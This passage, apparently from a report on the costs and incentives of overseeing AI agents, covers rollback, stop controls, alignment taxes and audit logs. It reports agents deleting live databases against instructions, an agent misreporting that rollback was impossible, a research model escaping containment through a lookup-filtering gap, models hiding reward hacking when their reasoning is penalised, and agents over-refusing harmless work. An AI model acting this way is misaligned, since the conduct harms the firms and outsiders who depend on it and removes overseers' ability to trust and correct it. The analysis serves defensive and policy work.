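If the agent has changed someone else's systems, the firm may have no earlier state to restore. Then it can only take a compensating action, such as charging back a mistaken refund or sending a correction. The usual design, the saga pattern, dates from 1987. It splits a long job into steps, pairs each with an offsetting step, and runs the offsetting steps in reverse order if the job fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes a recent version for agents, SagaLLM, in which a language model writes the offsetting steps while planning the job.

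Compensating actions are less dependable than restoring a copy. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that each one is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail. It may also be unclear whether there is anything to offset. For example, a payment system can return an error after the money has gone, and an agent that tries again may pay the customer twice.

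Suppose the shop asks an agent to tidy its delivery claims. At 3 p.m. the agent edits a file of claim rules, changes 200 order records incorrectly, and emails customers' names and addresses to a stranger. Staff notice at 5 p.m. The last backup ran at midnight, and the shop takes 20 orders an hour.

| Step | What the shop gets back | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | The whole file, from a checkpoint | Nothing of importance |
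| Change the database | Every record as it stood at midnight | 17 hours of orders, about 340 |
| Email customer data | Nothing | The customers' privacy |

With point-in-time recovery, the shop could return the database to its state just before 3 p.m. and lose only the 40 orders that came in afterwards. Replit also lets a customer view the old data without restoring it, so staff could correct the 200 records by hand and lose no orders. But even a perfect restoration would not help the people on the emailed list. The shop can warn them and ask the stranger to delete the message, but it can't stop the stranger from keeping a copy.

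The courier has a similar problem. The shop can correct "damaged in delivery" in its own order record, but the delivery company has already docked the courier's pay through its own payroll. Undo reduces the firm's own loss (F) much more than the loss to outsiders (E).

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, suggests a partial remedy. Each action outside the firm would carry a link to the record that justified it, so a firm that later found a false record could list every such action based on it. The shop would then know to contact the delivery company. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism.

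### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, a business-software community. On the ninth day, after a query returned empty results, the agent ran destructive commands that deleted the app's database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code, including eleven times in capital letters.

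The agent could reach live data because the app used one database for both testing and real use, which SaaStr hadn't realised. Afterwards the agent wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and nearly persuaded him to give up, but SaaStr did recover its data. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described how to roll back. It also doubted that "production" was the right word for such a new project.

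Replit had introduced rollback for code and data together two months before the deletion. According to *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), Neon, which supplied the database, kept a history of changes, typically for up to seven days. To restore a checkpoint, Neon created a branch that pointed to a past moment instead of copying the whole database, which made checkpoints fast and cheap. Soto, writing for Neon, presented the feature as a way to experiment freely with the agent, which is a commercial reason to build it.

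After the incident, Replit announced that it would separate test databases from live ones and keep the agent out of the live ones by default. This permission limit was the most important of the announced changes. Replit also promised better restore tools, access for the agent to Replit's documentation, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. SaaStr, which got its lost records back, doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze on changes. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Lemkin was to receive compensation.

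### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test version of the system. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also worked for deletions. The agent's command erased the live database in nine seconds.

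When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make it obvious which to choose. A token confined to the test environment should have prevented the deletion. PocketOS had wanted a token that could only change domains, but Abdelwahab doesn't list an ordinary token with that limit.

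Railway stored the backups with the volume, so they seemed to have gone too, and Crane restored the service from a three-month-old copy. But Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

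By then the loss had already affected people outside PocketOS. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored system, but the payment processor kept billing them. PocketOS recovered its records on Monday, too late to help anyone who had needed a car on Saturday.

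Better incentives alone would not have saved PocketOS, because a firm that thinks it is already protected may not buy more protection, even when it would pay for itself. A recent backup with another company would have been well worth its price, and PocketOS itself stood to gain most from it. But Crane had relied on Railway's backups, and blames Railway for burying in its documentation the fact that deleting a volume also deleted its backups.

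### Do firms add undo before or after a loss?

When the agent deleted the volume, Railway already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours if they had made it through the dashboard. Deletions sent through Railway's API, the interface for software, were immediate and permanent.

Another customer had found this gap 11 days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, described deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the API and losing live data. The post mentioned no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, quoted the documentation's warning that API deletions were permanent, and offered no way to recover the data.

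Railway closed the gap within days of the PocketOS deletion, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives that incident as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would make clearer what each token can do. Publicity may explain the difference, since one customer had asked for help in a support forum, while the other had named Railway's chief executive in a post that the press picked up. Railway may also have seen a person's mistake as isolated and an agent's as the first of many.

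Replit and Railway had both installed rollback for ordinary business reasons before their well-known losses. But it was built for people using a dashboard and did not cover software that bypassed it. Afterwards, both firms added protection on the route the agent had taken. These cases probably make firms look less prepared than they are, because a deletion that someone quickly reverses doesn't make the news.

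Undo also costs money to run and can get in the way of legitimate work, which helps explain why coverage is incomplete. Replit charges for the storage that point-in-time recovery uses. Customers can shorten the window to six hours or turn recovery off, and those on the more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days. In the support thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer who had deleted one service couldn't launch its replacement during the 48-hour hold, because the old volume still counted towards a resource limit. The reply was that customers could not force the deletion through early.

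### Holding an action until someone can check it

Railway's hold delays the irreversible step, and researchers have tried to extend that idea to everything an agent does. *Atomix* (2026) explains that snapshots aren't enough when an agent tries several plans at once, because it may already have sent messages or payments under the plans the firm rejects, and restoring a snapshot can't undo those. In its design, tools run when the agent calls them, but their effects become permanent only once the software approves the group of actions.

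Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give the example of an agent investigating an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to a staff channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they could leak the key. Cordon makes the agent's file changes in a shadow copy and queues its outgoing messages. It also tracks which earlier results each result came from, then checks the whole chain and either releases the changes and messages or discards them.

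Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that involved a risk of this kind. The harmful effect went through in all 45 under ordinary execution. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. Even if real cases resembled the test tasks, this result on such a small sample would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

The computing overhead was small, with a median time of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back local changes. Tasks finished 24.6–27.9% faster than with ordinary execution and used 23.6–28.4% fewer tokens. However, the timings leave out any wait for human approval, which is likely to be the main delay in practice. Some tasks also can't wait. An agent that asks a supplier for a price needs the reply before it can go on, so the firm has to release that email early. Atomix would help by letting a firm decide which actions must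 settle together, but someone has to make that decision for each kind of work.

Delay can protect outsiders as well as it protects the firm, since an email can't harm anyone if it is never sent. A delay would have stopped the list of customers' addresses from going out if the check looked for personal data. Like a sandbox, it would have missed the false claim about the courier, unless the shop had written a rule about blaming other people. Once Cordon releases an external action, it can only record what happened and support a compensating step.

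### Stopping one run, or every run

A stop control limits how much more harm an agent can do. The smallest kind halts one run. This causes little disruption, although it may leave work half-finished. If the refund agent stops after paying a customer but before marking the order as refunded, another agent could pay again. A firm can halt all of its agents by cancelling their credentials. A model company can withdraw a model everywhere, which halts all customers' agents that depend on it.

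OpenAI's recent experience shows how hard it can be to make a stop control work. In July 2026, its agents broke into accounts in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports that the company then paused research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. For the most serious alerts, the company now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

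On September 20, an OpenAI research model working on a question found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it tested its fixes.

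In November OpenAI announced a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as software that tracks every research job that draws output from a model and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a monitoring model reviews the reasoning and actions of a job's model. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job asks for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because that software works from a temporary copy of the permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

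Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the connected jobs get no more output until it works again. This addresses the kind of failure seen in September, when a broken control left the model running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, presents the halt system as part of a wider set of safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

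The 35 seconds start only when a person or program orders the job to stop. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds would make seven calls in that time. It would make 216 in the 18 minutes that OpenAI's staff took to learn of the September escape and acknowledge it, and 1,800 in the two and a half hours after that. The PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds, so even a 35-second halt would have come too late. Holding a single destructive command before it runs protects better than stopping the agent quickly afterward.

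### Why a firm might not press the button

Control Room covers research. OpenAI has a separate procedure for taking down a model in its customer-facing services, and stopping one of those services would lose the company sales as well as time.

Suppose a firm's agents earn $200,000 an hour, and an alert suggests that they may be doing serious harm. Investigating properly means stopping them for three hours, which costs the firm $600,000. The alert has a 5% chance of being right. If it is right and the agents keep running, the firm will lose $2 million and outsiders will suffer $30 million in harm. The firm will end up paying a tenth of that $30 million, which brings its total loss to $5 million. Its expected saving from stopping is 5% of $5 million, or $250,000. That is less than the $600,000 cost, so the firm keeps the service running. Society's expected saving is 5% of $32 million, or $1.6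 million. Even if stopping also costs customers $400,000, the total cost is $1 million, so society would gain by stopping.

In this example, the firm stops only if it thinks the alert has at least a 12% chance of being right, while society would want it to stop at about 3%. The control is still worth having for the firm, because stopping on an alert that was 50% likely to be right would cost it $600,000 and save it an expected $2.5 million. So the firm will build a stop control for the cases that threaten its own business.

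Firms stop agents that cause them trouble. In the poll that ITPro reported, 74% of industry leaders had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing agent. Customers could probably see those failures, so the firms could too. OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes accept a major setback because of harm to others. It wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But the Hugging Face break-in was public and had set off a Senate investigation, which made it riskier for OpenAI to carry on. The long delay in September came from a failed shutdown, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI was reluctant to stop.

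Agreeing on a rule before an emergency can make staff less likely to hesitate. Someone deciding during an alert can easily find reasons to wait for more evidence, particularly if they will have to explain the lost sales. OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires anyone who wants to continue to show that the alert is false. The rule still depends on staff following it, and the firm can change it.

Failing closed, which means shutting the service down whenever the stop system is unavailable, is harder to justify for a profitable service than for research. A stop system that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. If the service earns $200,000 an hour, those shutdowns would cost about $1.75 million a year, even if no agent misbehaved. A firm that fails open, keeping the service running, avoids that cost but can't rely on the control when other things are breaking too.

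Stops that don't shut down the whole agent are easier to use. The shop could suspend its agent's power to issue refunds or edit delivery records while letting it answer questions. If the trouble began with a new version, the shop could switch back to the previous one and lose almost no business. Either choice would cost less than a full shutdown, so the shop would act on more doubtful alerts. But someone still has to raise the alert. The courier can't halt the shop's agent, and under these arrangements can only complain and hope that someone at the shop takes the complaint seriously enough to halt it.

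## What does the evidence on the alignment tax say about the price of oversight?

The alignment tax is the extra cost of a safer system. Most published measurements cover the cost of training a safer model, which is very different from the cost of logging what the model does.

The idea of an alignment tax goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that a safe advanced AI would take significantly longer to build than an unsafe one. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, later distinguished two responses. Companies and governments can accept the tax, or researchers can find methods that reduce it.

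### Three taxes and a way to measure one of them

Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss in what the model can do. A development tax is the money, computing and staff time spent on making it safer. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release.

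Leike's rough guess was that training OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, which produced InstructGPT, added 5–20% to GPT-3's development cost. The first round of this training took about nine months. OpenAI later needed about three months, because it could reuse code and data.

Leike measures the performance tax by the extra computing a safer model needs to match the original. For example, a firm might run the safer model several times on the same task and keep the best answer. If it makes k attempts on a share p of its tasks and one attempt on the rest, the tax is

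(1 – p) + p × k – 1 = p × (k – 1).

Making two attempts at every task doubles the compute, which is a 100% tax. Making four attempts on 10% of tasks takes 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the original compute, which is a 30% tax. Leike's post puts it at 40% because it counts all four attempts as extra, including the one the firm would have made anyway.

This measure works less well for agents than for chatbots. The firm needs some way to recognise the best attempt, and an agent can't try several versions of an action such as issuing a refund and keep the best one unless it is working in a test copy. If the model refuses a legitimate task every time, more attempts won't help.

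### Would a 10% tax drive customers away?

Leike wrote that in competitive markets "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive", since customers who buy access to a model can easily switch. The 10% figure is not based on a measurement. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. Leike acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways.

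A 10% tax matters more when the model accounts for a larger share of the buyer's costs. Suppose the refund shop pays 10 cents in model fees for each refund and saves $3 of staff time. A 10% increase costs it one cent per refund, or $1,000 a year on 100,000 refunds. The shop would break even if the safer model prevented 50 failures a year that cost it $20 each. But a company that resells a model's answers for $1 each and pays 90 cents for the computing would lose nine cents of its ten-cent profit, which gives it good reason to switch models.

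The alignment tax also matters less when the system isn't competing for customers. Leike considers a developer that uses AI to do its own alignment research. If the research would otherwise cost 1% of the budget for a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to 11%, which the developer might well accept.

Leike's warning is therefore most plausible for companies that sell nearly identical models to buyers with thin margins. It is less useful for predicting what a deployer will pay for its own controls.

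### What safety training costs a model

The early evidence was mixed. OpenAI found that the first InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, although mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of the loss. But evaluators, on average, preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For most customers the performance tax was negative, though Leike notes that the comparison leaves out any legitimate requests that a safer model refuses.

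The alignment tax appeared again in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that reasoning training made models more capable but less safe. Subsequent safety training restored much of the safety but significantly reduced accuracy on three reasoning tests. Training on direct refusals restored more safety than training on examples of safe reasoning, but it also reduced accuracy more.

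That result applies to one order of training, and researchers have since tried to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning and using shorter reasoning examples. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for verifiable results.

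Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, measured the loss of general ability in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave each model two rounds of safety training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They then repeated the training with their own method, which is meant to protect general ability. Higher scores are better in every row.

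| Model and test | Before | After ordinary safety training | After the protective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: resisting harmful requests | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama: following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama: general knowledge | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen: resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen: following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen: general knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

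Ordinary safety training barely affected general knowledge but greatly weakened instruction following, which agents depend on. The protective method recovered about 60% of that loss for Llama and 97% for Qwen.

The method changes the direction of each training step. Each step adjusts all of the model's parameters at once, so it can be represented as an arrow. The method uses a small set of general tasks to find the directions that affect general ability, then removes the part of the safety step that lies along those directions. In two dimensions, if the safety step is (3, 4) and general ability depends only on the first number, the method changes the step to (0, 4). This protects only the abilities those tasks cover, and only approximately, because the directions shift as the model changes.

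The method also reduces one tax, the loss of ability, but adds another, longer training. In a simpler test with one round of training, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, the protective method 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data 4 hours 5 minutes. But the developer spends the extra hour only once, whereas customers would experience the loss of ability every time they used the model.

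Safety training can also start earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using text that included about 1% synthetic stories and articles about AI systems behaving well. When asked to choose between two actions in a risky situation, the ordinary model chose the harmful one 45% of the time, while the model trained on the extra text chose it 9% of the time. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points. Adding the text only in the last tenth of training achieved most of the benefit, so a developer could try it without training a new model from scratch. However, the test used written questions with two possible answers, and a model that chooses well on them might behave differently when using real tools.

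The alignment tax is harder to isolate in working agents. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions that third parties had altered to refuse less. Each version ran 150 times as an agent looking for flaws in test software. The altered version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 succeeded in 14.0% of runs and the original in 0.7%. For the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the figures were 10.7% and zero.

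Those results look like a very large alignment tax, but the altered Gemma models also did better on ordinary coding tasks, where safety training should matter less. The result was reversed for Qwen2.5-Coder, with a success rate of 2.0% for the altered model and 5.3% for the original. An altered Llama model couldn't use the tools properly. Removing a model's refusals can change its other abilities, so the gap between the two versions doesn't cleanly measure how much safety training reduced performance.

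*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) has the same difficulty, although it includes extra checks to address it. The study compared four models with versions altered to remove refusals, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. Another model judged which answer was more helpful. Users writing in other languages mostly lost more usefulness from safety training than English users did, and in many cases also got less protection. On the hardest questions the loss came mainly from refusals, while on the others the safer models more often gave less practical or less complete answers. A firm that tests its agent only in English, or counts only refusals, could therefore underestimate the alignment tax.

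*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing models, concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one means less of the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes the alignment tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative. That is a fair reading of these experiments, but most of them used models much smaller than those leading developers sell.

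### What run-time checks cost

A developer can also check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that do this, trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. *Exstill* (2026), a review of how the main developers screen their traffic, reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

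The 23.7% figure is an estimate. As *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, Anthropic sampled 1,000 real exchanges, counted how much text each classifier would read and write, and calculated the cost from those counts. A service with longer messages or a cheaper main model could have a different overhead.

Anthropic has since reduced the tax a great deal. *Exstill* gives more recent estimates of about 1% of computing for traffic to Claude Opus 4 and a false-refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different models and periods, but the fall is large enough that 23.7% is out of date as an estimate of the computing this kind of check uses.

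A cascade can reduce computing costs by running a cheap check on every request and passing only suspicious ones to a better check. Suppose the cheap check adds 0.5% to computing costs and flags 2% of requests, and the better check adds 25% to the cost of each request it runs on. The total overhead is 0.5% + 2% × 25% = 1%. But the better check never runs on attacks that the cheap one misses. If the cheap check catches 90% of attacks and the better one catches 95% of those, the cascade stops 85.5%. Running the better check on every request would stop 95% of attacks but add 25% to computing costs, which is 25 times the cascade's overhead.

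Checks also slow the agent down. If each check takes one second and the agent makes ten tool calls, checking before every call adds ten seconds to the run. The firm can avoid the wait by running the check in parallel, as OpenAI sometimes does with its Safety Reasoner, but then the refund may go through before the check finishes. The shop could sensibly compromise by waiting only before the payment and the email, which adds two seconds.

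Errors add up in a similar way. If each of ten checks wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, and the errors are independent, the checks together will interrupt about 0.5% of harmless runs. At 0.38% per check, they would interrupt 3.7%. On 100,000 refunds a year, roughly 500 customers would have to wait for a person to help at the lower rate, and 3,700 at the higher rate.

The alignment tax can be much heavier for some customers than the average suggests. In *BioFirewall* (2026), three Claude models screened biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless ones and Opus 4.8 with 6.6%. Haiku 4.5 refused none, but it also let every toxin through. A biology company could find Sonnet 5 almost unusable for this work, while the refund shop would never encounter this problem.

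Developers do accept some of these costs. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors for signs of misalignment whenever outside customers use its Astra model with tools, and acknowledges that the computing cost is significant. This counts against a strict reading of Leike's 10% warning, though OpenAI's cost could be under 10%, and a company with a leading model can afford more than a weaker competitor.

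### The price of readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can check it for problems. For example, a coding model might write that it will pass a test by copying in the expected answer instead of fixing the program. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the real task.

Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can make it less likely to disclose the ones it takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share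 of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

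A developer can avoid this by leaving the written reasoning out of the scoring, as in Google's comparison run. But shortcuts are often easier to see in the reasoning than in the finished work, and the developer gives up using that information as a training signal. The developer then has to detect shortcuts from the model's actions, perhaps with harder tests or more human review, and will miss some.

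Nobody has a good estimate of how much a developer gives up by not penalizing shortcuts. In Google's run the loss may have been close to zero, because shortcuts became more common even with the penalty. But this was a single small run, and a better-designed penalty might reduce shortcuts for a while before the model learns to hide them. A developer under pressure to release a model could find that tempting, because test scores would improve and the damage would be hard to see.

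Keeping reasoning readable could also come to limit a model's performance. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If such techniques make models faster or more capable, a developer that keeps all the reasoning in readable text will give up performance that its competitors don't.

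### Measures that pay for themselves

Some alignment researchers and company founders think the word "tax" is misleading. They point out that human feedback made language models both safer and far more useful, so companies adopted it without being told to. Such features, called alignment windfalls, already meet the firm's own test of saving more than they cost. Another example is Elicit, a research assistant that breaks a literature review into small steps. Its users' reputations depend on the results, so being able to check each step makes the product more valuable as well as easier to oversee.

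On this view, companies choose the most profitable approach they know about, but they may not know about every safety technique that would raise their profits. A researcher who finds one can change what firms do without a new law. The best outcome would be a safety technique so useful that companies couldn't compete without it.

The main objection is that a measure usually recovers its cost by preventing failures that the firm or its customers can already see. Human feedback teaches a model to avoid answers that people recognise as bad. If the refund agent falsely records "damaged in delivery", it still gets a good rating from a reviewer who sees only that entry and a satisfied customer. The same training could teach a more capable model to make its mistakes harder to spot. Leike argues that developers now take less time to apply today's methods before deployment, but that those methods will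 stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

Some of a windfall may have little to do with safety. Suppose the shop's agent reviews its plan before acting. Checking whether the refund will go through saves the shop money, but also checking whether the plan could wrongly hurt someone else takes a little more computing and saves the shop almost nothing. The technique is profitable overall, but the part that protects the courier still carries a small tax.

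But that tax is smaller once the shop has paid for a plan review. The second question might then cost a fraction of a cent, while building a review just for couriers could cost thousands of dollars. Windfalls are valuable partly because they make the next safeguard cheap enough for a conscientious firm to add or a customer to demand.

### Should safety training stop agents at all?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training agents to refuse often imposes an alignment tax without making them safer. They write that refusal works for a chatbot because the harm is in the text, which refusing withholds. When an agent deletes a customer's account, however, the harm depends on whether the agent was authorised to do so, and the model can't tell this from the command, which may look the same either way.

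They express this with three conditions. A good action must accomplish what the user intended, stay within the authority the user granted, and not follow instructions planted by an attacker. Writing auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses and A for the authority granted, the second condition is

auth(a) ⊆ A,

meaning that the action uses no power outside the grant. If an agent needs one folder but opens the whole account, it breaks this condition even when it completes the task. A score based only on whether the model refused or complied would miss that.

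Their evidence comes from three other studies. In one, models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, before reading anything from outside, compared with 3% for the untrained model. When an agent refused a harmless step later on, the software retried and often triggered the same refusal, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 13% to as much as 99%. Yet in one set of attacks, a trained model deleted an account 78% of the time because the request lacked the words it had learned to treat as suspicious, while the untrained model refused.

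Li and Zhao conclude that limits belong outside the model, in software that checks each action against what the user has authorised. The developer could then drop some of the training that makes the model refuse harmless work. Anthropic's internal exercise with an employee's access keys supports this.

Li and Zhao's broader claim, that no amount of training can make an agent's actions safe, goes further than the evidence. The failures come from one kind of training against planted instructions, and developers' other methods might do better. A firm can also tell the model what it may do, for example by writing "refund no more than $100 without approval" in its instructions, so the model doesn't necessarily lack that information. The model may not always obey, which is a good reason to enforce the limit elsewhere. Li and Zhao list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved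 problem.

The courier's case shows another gap, because the false entry passes all three conditions. Arguably the shop never authorised the agent to write falsehoods, but software can enforce that rule only where it has evidence about the delivery. Without that evidence, the courier depends on the model's trained tendency to write only what its information supports.

### Which taxes apply to infrastructure?

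Leike's three categories also help to separate the price of agent infrastructure from the price of a safer model.

| Measure | Performance tax | Development tax | Time-to-deployment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Possible loss of ability on any task | Data, computing and researchers | Training and testing before release |
| Leaving reasoning unpenalised | Possibly more shortcuts | Other ways to find shortcuts | Possibly longer training |
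| Run-time classifier | Computing, delay and false refusals | Building and updating the classifier | Testing before launch |
| Permission limit | Some legitimate actions blocked or delayed | Setting rules for each tool | Configuration before launch |
| Log | Usually very little | Software, storage and privacy protection | Little if the tracing code already exists |
| Stop control | None until it stops something, unless it fails closed | Building and testing it | Testing before launch |

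Only the first two rows involve changing how the model learns. The infrastructure in the other rows can slow an agent down or block its work, but it doesn't make the model worse at following instructions. So the losses that Sun and colleagues measured are not evidence that keeping an audit record would make an agent less capable. A firm that objects to a record-keeping rule needs other grounds, such as storage, staff time or the risk to customers' privacy.

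The two groups also differ in who controls them. A deployer can require approval for large refunds and drop it for small ones, then compare the results. It usually can't undo the developer's safety training for tasks where that training gets in the way. Being able to adjust infrastructure makes it less burdensome to use, but also lets a deployer remove safeguards that no longer serve its own interests.

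Better infrastructure could let developers reduce the training tax, as Li and Zhao hope, but many developers sell the same model to thousands of firms. A security company that runs its agent in a sealed test environment might safely use a model that refuses very little. Another customer might connect the same model to live systems with no limits. Unless the developer can tell those customers apart, it has to train the model for the careless one, so the careful one gets a model that refuses more than its setup requires.

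## Does liability make firms keep records or avoid them?

If the courier sues over the lost pay, the shop's log could help either side. It might show that the customer sent a photograph of a crushed delivery box, so the agent had some basis for writing "damaged in delivery". Or it might show that the customer wrote only that the machine arrived broken, which is most of what the courier needs to prove. When the shop decides how long to keep its logs, it doesn't know whether they would help or hurt it in a later dispute.

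If the false entry came from a fault in software the shop bought, a log could also help the shop recover money from the supplier or persuade an insurer to pay. But a firm that reviews its runs for harm also creates a record of problems it knew about, and a claimant could argue that the firm ignored them. When liability depends on what the firm knew, a firm that never reviewed its runs may be harder to hold liable.

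### When do records save a firm money in court?

Suppose 100 people a year each claim $20,000 from a firm, and its agent was at fault in 30 of those cases. If complete records let the court decide every case correctly, the firm pays $600,000 a year. Without records, the amount it pays depends on which side has the burden of proof.

| Records and rule | Claims the firm loses | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
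| Complete records | 30 | $600,000 |
| No records, and claimants must prove fault | 10 | $200,000 |
| No records, and the firm must disprove fault | 60 | $1,200,000 |

Having no records saves the firm $400,000 if claimants must prove fault, and costs it $600,000 if the firm must disprove it. More generally, if N people claim L dollars each, and the firm would lose a share u of the claims without records and a share f with them, the records save the firm

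N × L × (u – f)

before the cost of keeping them. A careful firm has a low f, so it gains more from records than a careless one does. Judges who understand this could treat a missing record as a sign of carelessness, which would raise u and give more firms a reason to keep records. That inference is weak while many firms delete traces after two weeks simply to save money.

The formula also assumes a constant number of claims, but a firm that lets outsiders see its records may face more claims.

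### Penalties for missing evidence

In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can make the other hand over relevant records, a process called discovery. A firm that should expect a lawsuit must stop deleting records relevant to it. If the firm carelessly loses electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order it to make up for the damage to the other side's case. The judge can assume the lost records were unfavourable to the firm, or decide the whole case against it, only if the firm meant to keep them from the other side.

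State courts have similar powers. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family of a 19-year-old who died in a crash asked a Florida court for such an order. The family alleges that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

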